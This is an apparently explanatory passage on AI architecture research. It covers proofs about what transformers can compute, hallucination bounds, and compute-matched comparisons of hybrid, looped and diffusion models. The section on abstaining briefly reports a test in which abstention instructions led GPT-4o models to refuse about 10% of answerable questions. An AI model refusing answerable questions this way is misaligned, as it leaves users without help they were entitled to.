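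Oak Lab also wants its systems to learn from each moment as it happens, without storing or replaying data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* (2024) reports that deep networks trained this way are often unstable or fail to learn, and proposes algorithms to fix these problems. AlphaZero avoided them by training on stored games, and its weights stayed fixed after training. AlphaZero is therefore a precedent for Ineffable's plan to do without human data, but a poor one for Oak Lab's plan to build systems that keep learning.

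According to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), Oak Lab's first research post compares ordinary gradient descent with NetworkIDBD, an extension of Sutton's 1992 method IDBD. IDBD gives each weight its own step size, which grows when successive corrections agree and shrinks when they conflict. In a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and a lottery number, the lottery number's weight would soon almost stop changing. In Oak Lab's own tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern, while ordinary gradient descent also learned noise. Sutton thinks separate step sizes would also help prevent forgetting, but the experiment tested only one part of his plan and did not include an agent that acts and plans.

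Ineffable seems to have published no results as of December 2026. Kahn mentions none in September, when the company confirmed six senior hires and declined to comment further. Javed warns that performance will almost certainly get worse before it gets better, because a new method starts far behind one that laboratories have refined for years. That is reasonable, but it means poor results in the next few years would be weak evidence about whether either company is on the right path.

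## What the proofs about transformers do and do not show

Researchers have proved some limits of transformers mathematically. One group of theorems concerns step-by-step problems that a transformer can't solve if it has to answer at once, and another concerns invented facts. Both give less reason to look for a replacement than one might expect, although critics cite them for that purpose.

### What one pass can compute

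Theorists usually compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of gates that each turn zeros and ones into a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

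A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0 if it stores its numbers with limited precision, around log n bits each for an input of n tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the proof replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit and then joins the circuits together. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages n numbers. If each layer needed a circuit of depth 20, a 100-layer network would need a circuit of depth 2,000, regardless of the input's length.

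Circuits of constant depth can still do a great deal, because they can be very wide. To find out whether three tokens contain an odd number of ones, a circuit can test simultaneously for at least one, at least two and at least three ones. The number is odd if only the first test passes or if all three do. For 1,000 tokens the circuit needs 1,000 tests, but they run in parallel, so the depth stays the same. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, report that a one-layer transformer was enough for this task in practice.

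### Five cups

Counting doesn't solve the cup game, because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2.

In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of moves is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1. Circuits for NC1 problems use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If a TC0 circuit could track five cups, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that a transformer can't track five cups in one pass rests on an unproven assumption. Tracking four or fewer cups is easier, because a circuit can split the problem into stages that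 only require counting.

The logarithm comes from combining swaps in pairs. Suppose a ball starts in position 1, and the swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. The first two swaps together carry the ball from 1 to 3, and the last two carry it from 3 to 5, so all four carry it from 1 to 5. A full solution records where each of the five positions goes. As when a looped model adds numbers in pairs, each round halves the number of steps left to combine, so a million swaps take only about twenty rounds. A fixed stack of layers can complete only a fixed number of rounds, so this method fails when the sequence of swaps is long enough.

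That may take a very large number of swaps, however. If a transformer used two layers for each round, 100 layers would be enough for 50 rounds, or about 10^15 swaps, far more than any language model can take as input. The theorem therefore can't explain why a large model loses track after 30 swaps. Weights that would handle 30 swaps exist, so the more likely explanation is that training didn't find them.

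Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024, without relying on unproven assumptions, that a transformer can't follow a chain of dependent look-ups with as many steps as it has layers once the input is long enough. But Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that for this limit to apply to one 28-layer model, the number of input tokens would need to have more than 10^34 digits.

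### What written steps add

A transformer that can write intermediate steps can track the cups much more easily. After each swap it writes down where the ball is, so its next pass needs only that note and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. Their results, with a later refinement by Li and colleagues, are as follows.

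| Written steps for an input of length n | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | At least every task that needs only a fixed-size record, updated at each token, including five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

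An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Most algorithms in everyday use meet this condition.

Ten steps add so little because, if each step is a yes or a no, they can form only 1,024 different chains. A wide circuit can check all of these at once and pick out the one in which every step is what the network would have produced. A chain of 1,000 steps has 2^1000 possible versions, far too many for this shortcut.

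Merrill and Sabharwal prove the result for polynomial time by making the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token that the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time, so a chain of polynomial length doesn't let the transformer solve problems that need more than polynomial time.

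This weakens the argument that transformers need replacing because they can't track state. Any polynomial-time procedure that a recurrent, looped or neurosymbolic system follows can also be carried out by some transformer that writes out the steps. A rival's advantage would have to be that it needs less computation or is easier to train. Needing less computation could still be decisive, since a linear recurrent layer that allows sign changes can track the swaps as it reads, without writing anything. Merrill and Sabharwal think that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others.

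### Loops compared with words

Latent reasoning can need far fewer steps than reasoning in written tokens. Xu and Sato prove that a looped transformer whose number of loops grows with log n can solve every problem in TC1, including the five-cups problem. TC1 allows circuits whose depth grows with log n. A transformer that writes as many tokens as the looped model has loops can solve only problems in TC0. The proof allows the looped model to be wider for longer inputs, and loops are strictly more powerful here only if TC0 and TC1 differ, which is also unproven.

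Xu and Sato also trained small models to combine 64 moves from a problem of the same type as the five cups. With two or four loops, a looped model was right 0.8% of the time, about the rate for guessing among 120 arrangements. With six loops, the number of rounds needed to combine 64 moves in pairs, it was always right. A model that wrote its steps also scored 0.8% with 16 steps but 100% with 32. But written steps did better when the models had to find the lowest cost of turning one string of characters into another, with 94.8% accuracy from 64 steps against 90.7% from eight loops.

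Writing out reasoning as tokens has an advantage over latent reasoning when a method depends on chance. A model that picks its tokens at random can estimate how many solutions a puzzle has by trying random candidates and counting the ones that work. Xu and Sato prove that latent reasoning can't match this on some counting problems, assuming that randomness makes such problems easier. But this may be a limit of the latent models they studied, which make no random choices until they output a token. Geiping's looped model, by contrast, starts from random numbers.

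### Where written steps help in practice

Kurtulush tested three open models from 2024 with and without written reasoning. Without it, a model had to answer within 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on code. With it, the model could write up to 2,048 tokens. Each benchmark supplied 800 questions, except HumanEval, which has only 164. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

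| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (mostly knowledge) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

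Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy much more in mathematics than on the knowledge and science questions, where it made hardly any difference. It helped more when a problem had more steps. Without written reasoning, the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54% on one-step problems to 7% on problems with seven or more steps, although that last group contained only 14 questions. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed above 91% in every group. The gap was still 60 to 65 points on a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, so the models weren't just remembering answers.

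Kurtulush had also predicted that forced reasoning would hurt performance on the knowledge and science questions, but it didn't. The one large loss came when the smallest model wrote code, and Kurtulush has no explanation for it.

These results are good evidence that writing helps with calculations with several dependent steps, but they don't show that the TC0 limit is the reason. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and even the shallowest of the three models has 28 layers, so a suitable network of that depth could probably solve them in one pass. Kurtulush acknowledges that the written answers also used much more computation and that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

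### Expressible and learnable

A theorem about expressive power proves only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may never find them. Xu and Sato proved that Coconut, which feeds its final vector back in as the next input, has the same expressive power as a looped transformer at these numbers of steps. But Coconut was harder to train, so they used looped models in their experiments. For the models that wrote out their steps, they used the correct steps of known algorithms as training data. A language model that has to plan a research project has no such steps to learn from and must work out which ones to write.

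It is also unclear how often people need one-pass state tracking. Following the variables in a long program and working out a chess position from a list of moves both require it, but summarising a letter mostly doesn't. A model with a code interpreter can write a short program to track the cups instead of tracking them token by token. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting results like these with the behaviour of real trained models is a central challenge for the field.

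### The proof that every model must be wrong

The diagonal argument about invented facts constructs a set of correct answers that every model on a list gets wrong at least once. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, count each stage of a model's training as a separate entry on the list, so further training cannot produce a model that gets the whole set right.

They then extend the argument to infinitely many errors. The correct answer to question 0 has to differ from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 has to differ from the answers of models 0 and 1, and so on. If models 0, 1 and 2 answer question 2 with "4", "7" and "9", the correct answer could be "10". Model 1,000 is then wrong about question 1,000 and every later one. (Mohsin and colleagues give a version with a slip in it. They choose which model to contradict by computing k mod (k + 1), which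 is always k, so their proof guarantees only one error per model.)

The reasoning in Xu's version is sound, but it doesn't show that the models fail on a useful subject. If f is addition, the method children learn at school gives the right answer every time. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but this shows at most that a given model would get some questions wrong. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that such proofs don't establish how much failure to expect on a particular task.

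Xu and colleagues say the result holds "regardless of model architecture", so it gives no reason to prefer a hybrid network, a JEPA with a planner or a symbolic theorem prover to a transformer. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the argument also applies to people.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that a model can get infinitely many questions wrong and still make errors extremely rarely. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that answers the first 40 questions correctly and all the others wrongly would make, on average, less than one mistake per trillion queries.

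### Unseen birthdays

A statistical argument about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, says more about everyday mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect gaps in the training data to a classification task, in which the model has to separate valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If we leave out two terms that are usually small, the theorem says:

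error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying

Suppose 20% of the statements in the mixture are about birthdays that the model has never seen. It can do no better than chance on these, so it misclassifies 10% of all the statements. When it generates such statements, at least about 20% of them will be false.

The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who are mentioned only once, roughly 20% of further mentions would probably concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to invent at least 20% of birthdays here. Their result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gave the first bound of this kind. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 bound puts the rate of invented facts at roughly the total probability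 of the missing facts, as long as possible unseen statements far outnumber training examples.

These bounds apply to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the data. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later training can change this. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so the same bound would apply to a hybrid network fitted to the same text. A JEPA doesn't assign probabilities to whole texts, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it can't work out a birthday missing from its training data either.

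### Abstaining and looking things up

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai's team, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. A model that always answered "I don't know", for example, would never make up a birthday. The summary adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. Its argument is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, because they count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer.

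A system that can abstain can also avoid the errors in the halting argument, which requires a yes or no answer for every program. It could run a program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, but it would leave many questions unanswered.

A model should abstain more readily when errors are penalized more heavily. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, proposed deducting points for errors but not for admitting uncertainty, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of half a point, that chance must be greater than one in three. With a penalty of nine points, it must be greater than 90%.

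Too much caution makes a model less useful. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have declined, but also led both models to refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current systems.

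Looking something up supplies a fact that the prompt leaves out. Majumdar defines a ceiling on reliability as the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the prompt resolves. Suppose a meeting could be in any of four equally likely rooms, which is two bits of uncertainty. If the prompt narrows this to two rooms, it resolves one bit, and the ceiling is 1/2 for any model, whatever its size. Checking a calendar supplies the other bit and raises the ceiling to 1. For a request to write a moving poem, the ceiling would stay below 1 whatever the model looked up, because the right answer depends on the reader's taste.

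*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Xu's theorem as a reason why models need outside aids such as search. Search can supply a missing fact, such as a birthday. But if the search tool is also a program working from a fixed database, the diagonal argument still applies, because the model and the tool together also form a program.

Models make some errors even when they have all the facts they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt and contains only one. They accept that a particular architecture can cause additional errors. A better network or better training is more likely to help with mistakes like this one than with questions about a birthday that was never recorded.

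## Whether new architectures win at equal training cost

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle carry out any polynomial-time procedure, so the main test of a new architecture is whether it learns more from the same training budget. In the best-controlled recent comparison, a hybrid model was up to about twice as efficient as a transformer. The transformer's own advantage over its predecessor was far larger, and it grew with the training budget.

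### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Networks should be trained on the same text when their architectures are compared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which older collections of web text mostly differed by up to a factor of three in how efficiently models learned from them. A new network trained on better text could therefore look up to three times as efficient even if its architecture were no better.

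The networks should also use the same amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Comparing models with equal numbers of parameters can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues tested transformers that reuse their parameters, an early kind of looped model. These did slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but needed more compute per parameter.

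Both networks also need careful tuning, and the older one often gets less. For example, Gundlach's team first trained a small LSTM with the recommended amount of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so a researcher who kept the recommended setting would have credited the transformer with an advantage that came from tuning.

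### A constant gain or a better slope

A new design's compute multiplier is how many times more training compute the old design needs to match it. Researchers have to measure it at several model sizes because it can change with size.

Suppose both designs approach the same lowest possible loss, and the old design's distance from it is K/C^a, where C is the training compute. If the new design has a smaller K and the same exponent a, its multiplier is the same at every size. If its exponent is larger, the multiplier grows. For two designs that tie at 10^20 operations, where the new one's exponent is 10% larger,

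multiplier = (C / 10^20)^0.1

| Compute used by the new design | Constant gain | Exponent 10% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 4 |

A laboratory that tested both new designs at 10^18 operations would keep the one with the constant gain and reject the one that is better for its largest models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited compute can prevent researchers from discovering such improvements as well as using them. This is a problem for start-ups that can't afford large tests.

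### How the transformer pulled ahead of the LSTM

The change from LSTMs to transformers is the best-documented case of a better slope. Kaplan's team trained both on the same data with inputs of the same length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of an input as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect from a network that has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory.

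Gundlach and colleagues measured the slopes with transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each design. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. If the trend continued to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, an LSTM would need about 352 times as much compute as an early transformer.

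The team also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later improvements, including changes to how the network encodes position and keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's, so such refinements seem to give a roughly constant gain. The gains also overlap. In a small test, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains had predicted 21.7 times. Combining the gains reported for several new techniques is therefore likely to overestimate their total effect.

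Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 2023 and estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of roughly 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to a better division of compute between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else they included. The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both improve efficiency more at larger compute budgets. The better division came from Hoffmann's scaling law. For a developer with ten times the compute, Kaplan had recommended making the model about 5.4 times as large and using 1.9 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended multiplying both by about 3.2.

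The finding that the gap grows is more believable than the estimate of its size, because the experiments used thousands of times less compute than the models of 2023. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since its training sent corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time. But every input was only 128 tokens long, which limited the transformer's advantage on later tokens.

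The same work shows that the choice of baseline can create an appearance of progress. If a laboratory keeps training the same kind of transformer with larger and larger budgets, its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all when it is a slightly older transformer.

### Olmo Hybrid at 7 billion parameters

In April 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the most informative recent comparison, between its Olmo Hybrid and its transformer, Olmo 3. In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, each position can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet, the linear recurrent layer that can change the sign of what it stores, and kept full attention in the rest. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens.

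Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer. The two models process tokens at about the same speed, so Olmo 3 used about 2 times as much compute to reach the same MMLU score and about 1.5 times as much to reach the same loss.

At the end of training, however, Olmo Hybrid did not outscore Olmo 3 in every comparison. The table gives Olmo 3's score first and Olmo Hybrid's second. Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining run and uses selected data.

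| Test | After pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3, 27.0 | 59.8, 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6, 17.1 | 32.1, 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0, 67.4 | 67.3, 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9, 75.5 | 78.2, 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5, 66.8 | 71.3, 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder exam) | 31.2, 35.7 | 36.6, 43.1 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3, 2.9 | 17.8, 17.7 |
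| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7, 13.2 | 23.8, 23.7 |

The hybrid was initially worse at code, which is odd because tracking variables through a program is the standard example of what its recurrent layers should do well.

The largest gains came on long inputs. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in texts of different lengths. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0. But Merrill's team had also removed the hybrid's explicit position signals before this test, because recurrent layers already process text in order. When they instead kept the signals and extended them as they had in Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. The new layers therefore account for about 6 of the 14 points, and the other 8 came from a change the team didn't try on Olmo 3. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.2.

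After both models had trained on long written solutions, the hybrid also lost to Olmo 3 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, by 55.2 to 57.6, though it won on MMLU by 80.5 to 74.9. In versions that answer without long reasoning, the hybrid scored 10.2 on the AIME and Olmo 3 scored 20.4. Merrill and colleagues suspect that training data designed for Olmo 3 suited the hybrid less well. They also had problems with small rounding errors, which can build up each time a recurrent layer updates its memory. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off a standard speed-up or stored the memory more precisely. In a test with outputs of about 4,000 tokens, the hybrid generated 3,077 tokens a second with the speed-up and 1,565 without it, while Olmo 3 generated 2,164.

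Even so, reinforcement learning could need fewer chip-hours with the hybrid. Each answer uses less memory, so fewer chips can generate a whole batch at once. For answers of 32,000 tokens, Merrill's team projected 58,900 chip-hours for the slower, stable version of the hybrid and 73,800 for Olmo 3.

The comparison is also imperfect because Olmo Hybrid used a newer mixture of training text, made for the larger Olmo 3 32B, and a different schedule for reducing the learning rate. It had slightly more parameters (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion), and its mid-training followed the larger model's recipe. Early tests with the old text mixture showed similar trends, but nobody repeated the whole run with it. Some of the 49% saving could therefore come from better data, especially as MMLU tests a lot of factual knowledge.

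### What the smaller runs add

To remove these differences, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models on identical data with the same optimizer settings. They used seven model sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and five amounts of data for each. The hybrid performed best within this range. At 10^20 training operations, its loss on the fitted curves was 2.71, compared with 2.78 for the transformer, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

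Projections to larger models are much less certain. The fitted curves suggest that a transformer would need 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 7 billion parameters, but the 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 3.47. At 70 billion parameters the estimate is 1.89, with an interval from 0.71 to 5.81. Both intervals include 1, which would mean the hybrid saves no tokens.

The team got a clearer result by assuming that all the designs had the same exponents and refitting the other constants in the scaling law. The hybrid's data constant B was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, and their intervals didn't overlap. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss at any model size. But the same fit gives the hybrid a slightly higher minimum loss, E, of 1.58 against 1.55. At 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens,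 these differences almost cancel, and the formula predicts a loss of about 2.15 for both models. The difference in E may well be noise, and the 7-billion-parameter hybrid had a lower loss than the transformer when actually trained, 2.14 against 2.17. Still, a reliable difference in one constant doesn't guarantee a saving at full scale.

Merrill and colleagues found no reliable difference in the exponents, which suggests a constant gain. But the interval for the transformer's data exponent runs from 0.15 to 0.30, so they couldn't have detected a 10% difference. Hybrids could still have a better slope, though these experiments give no reason to expect one.

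It is also unclear why the hybrid learned faster. Merrill's team suggests that language modelling consists of many small tasks. If a network can represent a task exactly, it needs only a few examples to learn it. Otherwise it must memorise many cases, which uses up data and parameters that could have gone to other tasks. On this account, being able to track state would improve a model's results even on questions that don't require tracking state.

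One of the team's tests counts against this explanation. When they removed the factor of 2 that lets the recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, change signs, the 1-billion-parameter hybrid predicted text just as well. Its average error was 0.667 bits per byte, compared with 0.669 for the version that can change signs and 0.682 for the transformer. Hybrids with Mamba-2, another recurrent layer, scored 0.698, worse than the transformer. Something about Gated DeltaNet helps, but it may not be state tracking. Merrill and colleagues also mention more stable training as a possible reason, since Olmo Hybrid's run had fewer sudden jumps in the size of its corrections.

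### A task that needs both kinds of layer

On an artificial task, by contrast, the reason for the hybrid's advantage is clear. The input contains a long list of zeros and ones, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The model must output the digit that the first variable points to after the swaps. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this at any length. Its recurrent layers track the swaps, and an attention layer then looks up the digit. Alternatively, an attention layer can first look up all five digits, and the recurrent layers then swap them.

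A purely recurrent model fails because its fixed-size memory can't hold an arbitrarily long list. A transformer that answers in one pass fails because following the swaps is the same problem as tracking five cups. This half of the theorem therefore again assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

The team then trained small four-layer models on the task and reported the best run of each design. With 128 swaps and 128 digits, the hybrid was right every time, the recurrent model 64% of the time and the transformer 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Without sign changes, the hybrid dropped to 57%, so sign changes matter on this task even though they made no difference on ordinary text. The theorem can't fully explain the transformer's failure, because it concerns arbitrarily long inputs and the transformer was right only 51% of the time after four swaps in a simpler test with no list to look up. In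 that test, training probably failed to find a good solution.

### Which developers have adopted hybrids

Several developers have built hybrids without waiting for better evidence. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 combines attention with Gated DeltaNet. In Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, a quarter of the layers use attention and the rest are recurrent layers related to Gated DeltaNet. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses attention in only 15% of its sequence-mixing layers and Mamba-2 in the rest. Hybrids appeal to developers mainly because they need less memory and generate long texts faster. Moonshot AI, for example, advertised 75% less memory for stored keys and values. None of the three models has sign changes, so their spread provides little evidence about the value of state tracking.

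*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, explains that earlier linear attention layers saw limited use because they tend to spread their attention over many tokens. This makes them worse at tasks that depend on picking out exactly the right token, such as code completion. Newer layers with learned gates recover some of this precision.

The Chinese developer MiniMax tried a hybrid and went back. Its M1 model, which had 456 billion parameters, combined linear and standard attention and could take inputs of a million tokens, according to MiniMax (2025) in its *MiniMax-M1 Technical Keynote*. For M2, released in October 2025, the company returned to full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, concluded that the cheaper kinds of attention were not yet clearly better than the full version in a commercial system, as MiniMax (2025) explained in *Why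 Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

Some of the reasons concerned engineering. LMSYS (2025), an organisation that develops software for running language models, lists three problems from MiniMax's account:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, which makes it risky to store its memory in the low-precision numbers that companies use to save money. Merrill's team later ran into the same problem.
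- Services save money by reusing stored results when many requests begin with the same text. With ordinary attention, software can reuse the results up to any token. A recurrent layer keeps only its latest memory, so the software must save copies at the right points.
- In speculative decoding, a recurrent layer has to restore its earlier memory whenever the large model rejects tokens that the small one drafted.

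Better software could solve all three, but MiniMax also found that answers got worse. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that, at larger scale, models with linear or windowed attention had severe trouble connecting clues from different parts of a long document. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* confirm that the company tested a mixture of full and windowed attention before keeping full attention throughout. Small experiments may not reveal such losses, which is a good reason to be careful with projections from models of 1 billion parameters. But MiniMax's linear layer was Lightning Attention, a simpler design than Gated DeltaNet, and neither account gives results for a hybrid like Olmo's.

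MiniMax is still working on attention that needs less computation. In May 2026 it previewed sparse attention, in which each position draws on only a selected part of the earlier text. In *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the company claims that this generates text 15.6 times as fast when the input has a million tokens. Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long inputs but doesn't give the network a running memory.

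### Looped models at equal compute

A looped model usually compares well with a transformer that has the same number of parameters, because it uses each parameter several times per token. The abstract of the Ouro paper, for instance, compares models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters with other models of up to 12 billion. But a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its stack of layers four times does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of 10 billion. The models also had different training data, so the comparison shows that looping saves memory but doesn't show that it saves compute.

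In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues made a fairer comparison between an ordinary 24-layer transformer and looped models that did the same amount of computation, such as 12 layers run twice. All the models were trained on the same text, but the looped ones had fewer parameters because they reused layers. They were worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but about as good on several kinds of reasoning problem and sometimes better. This fits the view that reasoning depends more on depth, and factual knowledge more on the number of parameters. These results give a developer with plenty of memory little reason to use loops in pretraining.

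### Text diffusion when data runs short

When fresh text is plentiful, diffusion models take much more compute to train than left-to-right models. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), Shen Nie and colleagues, who later built LLaDA, found that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Both kinds of model improved with compute at about the same rate, so the disadvantage stayed roughly constant as compute grew.

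The result changes when text is scarce and the model has to read it many times. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that left-to-right models gained little from repetition after about four passes, whereas diffusion models kept improving for around a hundred. With enough compute, diffusion reached a lower loss. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Jinjie Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code repeated about 150 times. The diffusion model eventually overtook the left-to-right one.

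The likely reason is that diffusion turns the same text into many different exercises. A left-to-right model gets the same 20 prediction tasks from a 20-word sentence on every pass. A diffusion model can train on the sentence with any combination of words hidden, and there are about a million combinations, so it takes longer to memorise the answers.

But the left-to-right models may have needed different tuning for so much repetition. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues found that when data was scarce, the best setting for weight decay was about 30 times the usual one. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero and discourages memorisation. They estimated that by combining this setting with averaging the predictions of several models, left-to-right training could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. Ni's team did try adding noise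 to their left-to-right model, which narrowed the gap without closing it, so diffusion probably has a real advantage here, but it is uncertain how large that advantage would be over a better-tuned left-to-right model.

Both diffusion studies found that more unique data delays the point at which diffusion wins, so reaching it may take far more compute than laboratories with trillions of tokens of general text have. It could come much sooner where text is scarce, as in a rare language or a specialised branch of engineering. Developers there would be able to use more compute to make up for the lack of data.

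### Cheaper training or a higher ceiling

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1 times a year. At that rate, Olmo Hybrid's multipliers of 1.5 and 2 equal about four to six months of growth. A developer who kept the transformer could reach the same loss by waiting or spending more. Gains of this size therefore make progress less expensive, but they don't show that transformer performance has a limit.

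When one architecture improves faster with added compute than another, the slower one's higher training cost becomes harder to distinguish from a ceiling on its performance. Gundlach estimates that an LSTM could in principle have matched an early transformer of 2023 with 352 times the compute, but nobody could have paid for that, and the gap would have widened with further scaling. If a new design had the same kind of advantage over transformers, transformers would have a practical limit. So far, no hybrid, looped model or diffusion model has shown such an advantage in a matched comparison.

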